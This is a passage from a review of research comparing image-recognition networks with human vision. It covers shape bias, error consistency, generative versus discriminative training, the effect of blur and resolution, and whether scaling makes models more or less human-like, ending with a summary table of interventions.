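All three generators had a shape bias close to the human one, but only Imagen had a higher error consistency than CLIP. All three were also much worse than people at recognising rotated pictures. The procedure alone can change a shape bias substantially. In the two rows for CLIP, using one description instead of 80 raised the same network's shape bias by 23 points but lowered its accuracy and error consistency.

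Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in size, training data and image resolution, so generation may not be the cause of these results. Wolff and colleagues suspected resolution, because Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blur does. They shrank the test pictures to the same size for an OpenCLIP network, a public version of CLIP, without retraining it. Its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the pictures instead, with a width of 2.5 pixels, raised error consistency to 0.37 and shape bias from 60% to 96%. Accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the human level.

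The researchers tried many blur widths on the benchmark itself, so the best width's result could be partly due to chance. But they also tested a filter based on earlier measurements of which patterns people can see in 200 milliseconds, the viewing time in the benchmark, and it gave an error consistency of 0.365. Part of the gap between people and networks therefore seems to arise because the networks receive fine detail that people cannot use in a brief view.

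An ordinary classifier can thus make more human-like errors than Imagen did. This removes the main evidence that learning to generate pictures is necessary for such errors, but it does not explain everything Jaini and colleagues found. Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 93% even with pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, so shrinking cannot explain its bias. Another later test, *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), found that diffusion classifiers relied more on the background than an OpenCLIP network with the same text encoder did.

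Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, compared the two kinds of learning within a single design. Their networks learn how probable a picture and its label are together, which splits into two parts:

$$\ln p(x, y) = \ln p(y \mid x) + \ln p(x)$$

Training on the first part alone gives an ordinary classifier, while training on only the second teaches the network which pictures are likely but not how to label them. The researchers trained 11 networks with different mixtures of the two, with generative weights from 0 to 1.

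On all six tests, some mixture of generative and classification training came closest to people. The network with a generative weight of 1 did badly on the tests that involve labels because it had not learned to classify, so the comparison with a weight of 0, or classification training alone, is more informative. Adding some generative training raised the shape bias to nearly 70% and improved error consistency, although error consistency remained below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The best weight depended on the test. It was about 0.3 for matching the image regions people use and 0.8 for predicting how people's answers split on ambiguous pictures.

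### The dispute over scale

Larger datasets and text descriptions may make networks more human-like without any special training method. The evidence comes mostly from networks' answers. A large ViT trained on about 14 million images has a shape bias of 42% and an error consistency of 0.21. ViT-22B, a much larger network trained on 4 billion images, has a shape bias of 87% and an error consistency of 0.26. CLIP, which was trained with text on far fewer images than ViT-22B, has an error consistency of 0.28. The networks differ in size as well as training data, and the 0.02 difference between CLIP and ViT-22B is too small to rank the two, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of scale.

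Linsley and colleagues argue that improving accuracy no longer produces better models of primate vision. Their evidence comes from brain recordings and maps of important image regions. To compare a network with a monkey's brain, researchers record neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. They fit a weighted sum of the network's internal activity to each neuron's responses to some pictures, then check how well the sum predicts its responses to others.

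Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted these responses better up to an accuracy of about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation. Beyond that, the best scores declined. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on a second set of recordings and found a similar reversal. EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

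The ClickMe maps showed the same pattern. Agreement with people was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and dropped sharply in more accurate networks. This ranking may partly reflect the measure, because a gradient map records how a network responds to small pixel changes, and adversarial training directly changes that response. The first version of *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* (2025) claimed that the trend "has reversed". The abstract of the current version instead describes a plateau that has become a decline in some cases.

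The two sets of results do not directly conflict. Linsley and colleagues accept that networks' error patterns have become more like people's. For instance, a network and people may both fail when an object is small or dark, even if they rely on different parts of the picture.

Increasing scale can also make errors more human-like up to a point, and then less so. On the model-vs-human benchmark, Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency with people is 0.674, for a model with 67% accuracy. This limit falls to 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. Larger networks can therefore become more human-like while they are still less accurate than people, but web-scale models already outperform people on some distorted images.

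### Whether gains carry over to other tests

In the table, arrows point from a comparison network to the changed one, and an empty cell means these studies gave no result. The table includes blur at test time, although it is not a change in training, because it shows how much the input alone can matter. The column for image regions uses the ClickMe maps, and the similarity scores are for broadly different categories. Accuracy is measured on the model-vs-human images unless the cell names another test.

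| Change | Shape bias | Error consistency | Image regions | Similarity judgements | Accuracy on difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of important regions (ViT) | | | 29% → 73% | | |
| Similarity judgements | | | | 36–57% → 66–69% | up to 9.5 points higher on ImageNet-A |
| Noise in training | 21% → 57% | 0.21 → 0.24 | | | 56% → 57% |
| Developmental diet | 34% → 90% | | | | about doubled for severe noise, blur and weather (balanced version) |
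| Some generative training | up to nearly 70% | higher | higher | | |
| Larger ViT and more images | 42% → 87% | 0.21 → 0.26 | lower in the most accurate networks | | 73% → 80% |
| Blur at test time only | 60% → 96% | 0.28 → 0.37 | | | 78% → 72% |

Shape bias and error consistency rose together in every row that has both, but the size of one gain poorly predicts the size of the other. Noise in training and blur at test time each raised shape bias by 36 percentage points, yet error consistency rose by 0.03 in one case and 0.09 in the other. We therefore can't infer from the developmental diet's 56-point gain in shape bias how human-like the resulting model's errors are. Researchers could measure this without recruiting participants, because the model-vs-human benchmark already contains people's answers to each image.
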